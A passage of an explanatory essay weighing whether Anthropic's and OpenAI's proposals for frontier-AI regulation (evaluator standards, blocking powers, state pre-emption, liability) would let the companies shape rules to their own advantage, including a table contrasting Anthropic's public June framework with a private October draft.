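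A law could make favouritism harder by requiring developers to publish their criteria for access, explain refusals and let customers appeal to an outside body. Without these requirements, a rule that makes companies restrict dangerous models could give them a legal excuse to shut out competitors.

### Exemptions, costs and outside support

The simplest reply to Sacks and Ng is that small companies would be exempt. Anthropic's framework applies only above high thresholds for revenue or research spending, and Lehane wants to exempt start-ups and researchers who work far from the frontier. He also warned against turning frontier safety policy into a policy against open weights. Khan is less reassured by OpenAI's promise to protect innovation. She points out that testing and audits would still add to a start-up's costs as it was about to enter the frontier tier, and that OpenAI did not specify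 the threshold or who would pay.

The cost of complying with Anthropic's framework looks fairly small. The $5 million assumed in the earlier example would be 0.5% of annual research spending for a company that has just reached the framework's threshold of $1 billion. But delays could hurt a start-up more than paperwork, because it may have only one product and investors who want quick results, whereas a large developer can sell its older models while a new one waits for approval.

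The proposals would also burden the companies making them, since a power to block models would most affect the companies with the most capable models. Anthropic called for such a power on 10 June, lost the use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to a government order two days later, and repeated the call in July. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but thinks that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice.

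A proposal that costs a developer money can still benefit it commercially if it costs rivals more. The size of the donations also does not show whether the motive is profit or concern about safety. Anthropic's $40 million would be a reasonable investment if the company expected even a fifth of the $200 million yearly gain in the example above, but it would also be a reasonable gift if the company were worried about catastrophe.

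Better evidence comes from people who would not profit. The AI Futures Project wants domestic rules on the pace of AI because it fears an existential catastrophe, and the critics of the October draft wanted stronger rules than Anthropic had offered. Neither group is simply repeating a company's message. Public First Action is not an independent supporter, however, because Anthropic supplied a quarter of the money it had raised by the end of June. The employees who signed the July statement also have a financial interest, since many own shares in their companies. Karpf also notes that the AI safety community is very small, and that researchers and evaluators often know the people they judge.

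Disinterested support does not rule out capture. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Outside support makes it more likely that a rule has a public purpose, but one has to examine its terms to find out whether a company has shaped it to its own advantage.

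### Do the rules bind their authors equally?

As written, Anthropic's June framework is as strict on the company as on its rivals. Anthropic is far above the thresholds, and it asked that an agency hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". Linking fines to revenue would put more pressure on the largest firms. A fine of 1% of annual revenue would cost Atlas, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue, $200 million, and would cost a company with $600 million in revenue $6 million.

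In practice, the burden would differ. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and works with outside evaluators, so a law requiring both would change little for it and might force competitors to change. This is the strongest part of Karpf's case. It does not make the requirement a bad one, because the first company to adopt a good practice will always find it easier to comply with a law requiring it. Supporting a blocking power or a long wait before internal use would be a better sign of sincerity, since Anthropic could not comply with either just by continuing its current practices.

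OpenAI's June paper would also apply the same tests to every developer of the most capable models, but a developer could release a model despite a bad result. Under the paper's proposals, federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. This is a sensible precaution for sensitive government work, but it would give companies already working with CAISI a head start in selling to the government, an advantage that has received little attention. Open access to evaluation, with a fixed deadline for newcomers, would limit that advantage.

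### Who would write the standards?

Khan thinks the design of the tests is the most lasting source of industry influence in OpenAI's paper, because CAISI would rely partly on the companies' own measurements. She argues that even a neutral law would in effect be an industry regime if industry wrote the benchmarks it relied on.

To limit that influence, she wants binding standards to go through the normal federal process, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone and explains its choices. Smaller companies had no such chance to comment on the private August framework for reviewing models.

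Anthropic's June framework does fairly well on this test. The government would develop standards for evaluators and could license and rate them. It could also assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, so that a company could not choose the most lenient. Anthropic also suggested that a government agency might eventually replace the private evaluators. The October draft does badly because it has self-certified evaluators and no government standards, which would give developers much more influence over what counted as an adequate evaluation.

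### Did the private draft match the public position?

Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft as a version of the June framework, but they differ on several important points.

| Subject | Public framework, June | Private draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards, possibly licences | Certify themselves | Testing and auditing, plus embedded evaluators |
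| Blocking a model | Several options, including direct action by an agency | Only through a federal judge | Should cover training and internal use as well as release |
| State safety laws | Displaced only by an equally strong federal law, and narrowly | Displaced, with a ban on state suspensions | States free to go further in most areas |
| Lawsuits | Compliance gives no immunity | State common law on liability remains | Compliance gives no protection |

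Anthropic's lobbyists mostly chose published options that protect developers, and their positions on evaluators and state laws were not among the published options. The draft does agree with the framework on lawsuits, and the role of the judge was among the June options, so on those two points Anthropic could argue that its lobbyists had only chosen from what was published.

A less obvious change concerned evaluators' findings. To prevent arbitrary decisions, one June option would have forbidden the agency to act on its own view of a model's risk, but an evaluator's finding of significant risk would have been enough for it to seek a remedy. The October draft would have required the Commerce Department to make its own case, with no deference to the evaluator, making it harder to act on the evaluator's warning.

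One innocent explanation is that the lobbyists may have been looking for a text that could win votes, since Cimino said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not constrain regulation. Another is that the June export controls gave Anthropic good reason to want protection from officials. If Amodei hadn't read the draft, as he said, it is less likely that the company deliberately planned to say one thing and seek another. It would also mean that a company can circulate a bill in its own name without its chief executive checking whether it matches his public promises.

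On this evidence, the October draft fits Karpf's kind of capture better than Sacks's. It would have made the largest companies harder to supervise and displaced some of the state rules they already face, while adding little burden on small ones. The June framework and the November essay are weaker fits for either kind, because both would give outsiders more power over Anthropic.

OpenAI's record has a similar inconsistency. In April it supported an Illinois bill that would have limited when people could sue developers over disasters, including those with 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a developer would have been protected if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. In June OpenAI wrote that the law should preserve accountability for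 severe harm and avoid "blanket safe harbors". The two positions are technically compatible because the Illinois protection had conditions, but a developer that had merely been careless could have met them, and its victims might have had no claim.
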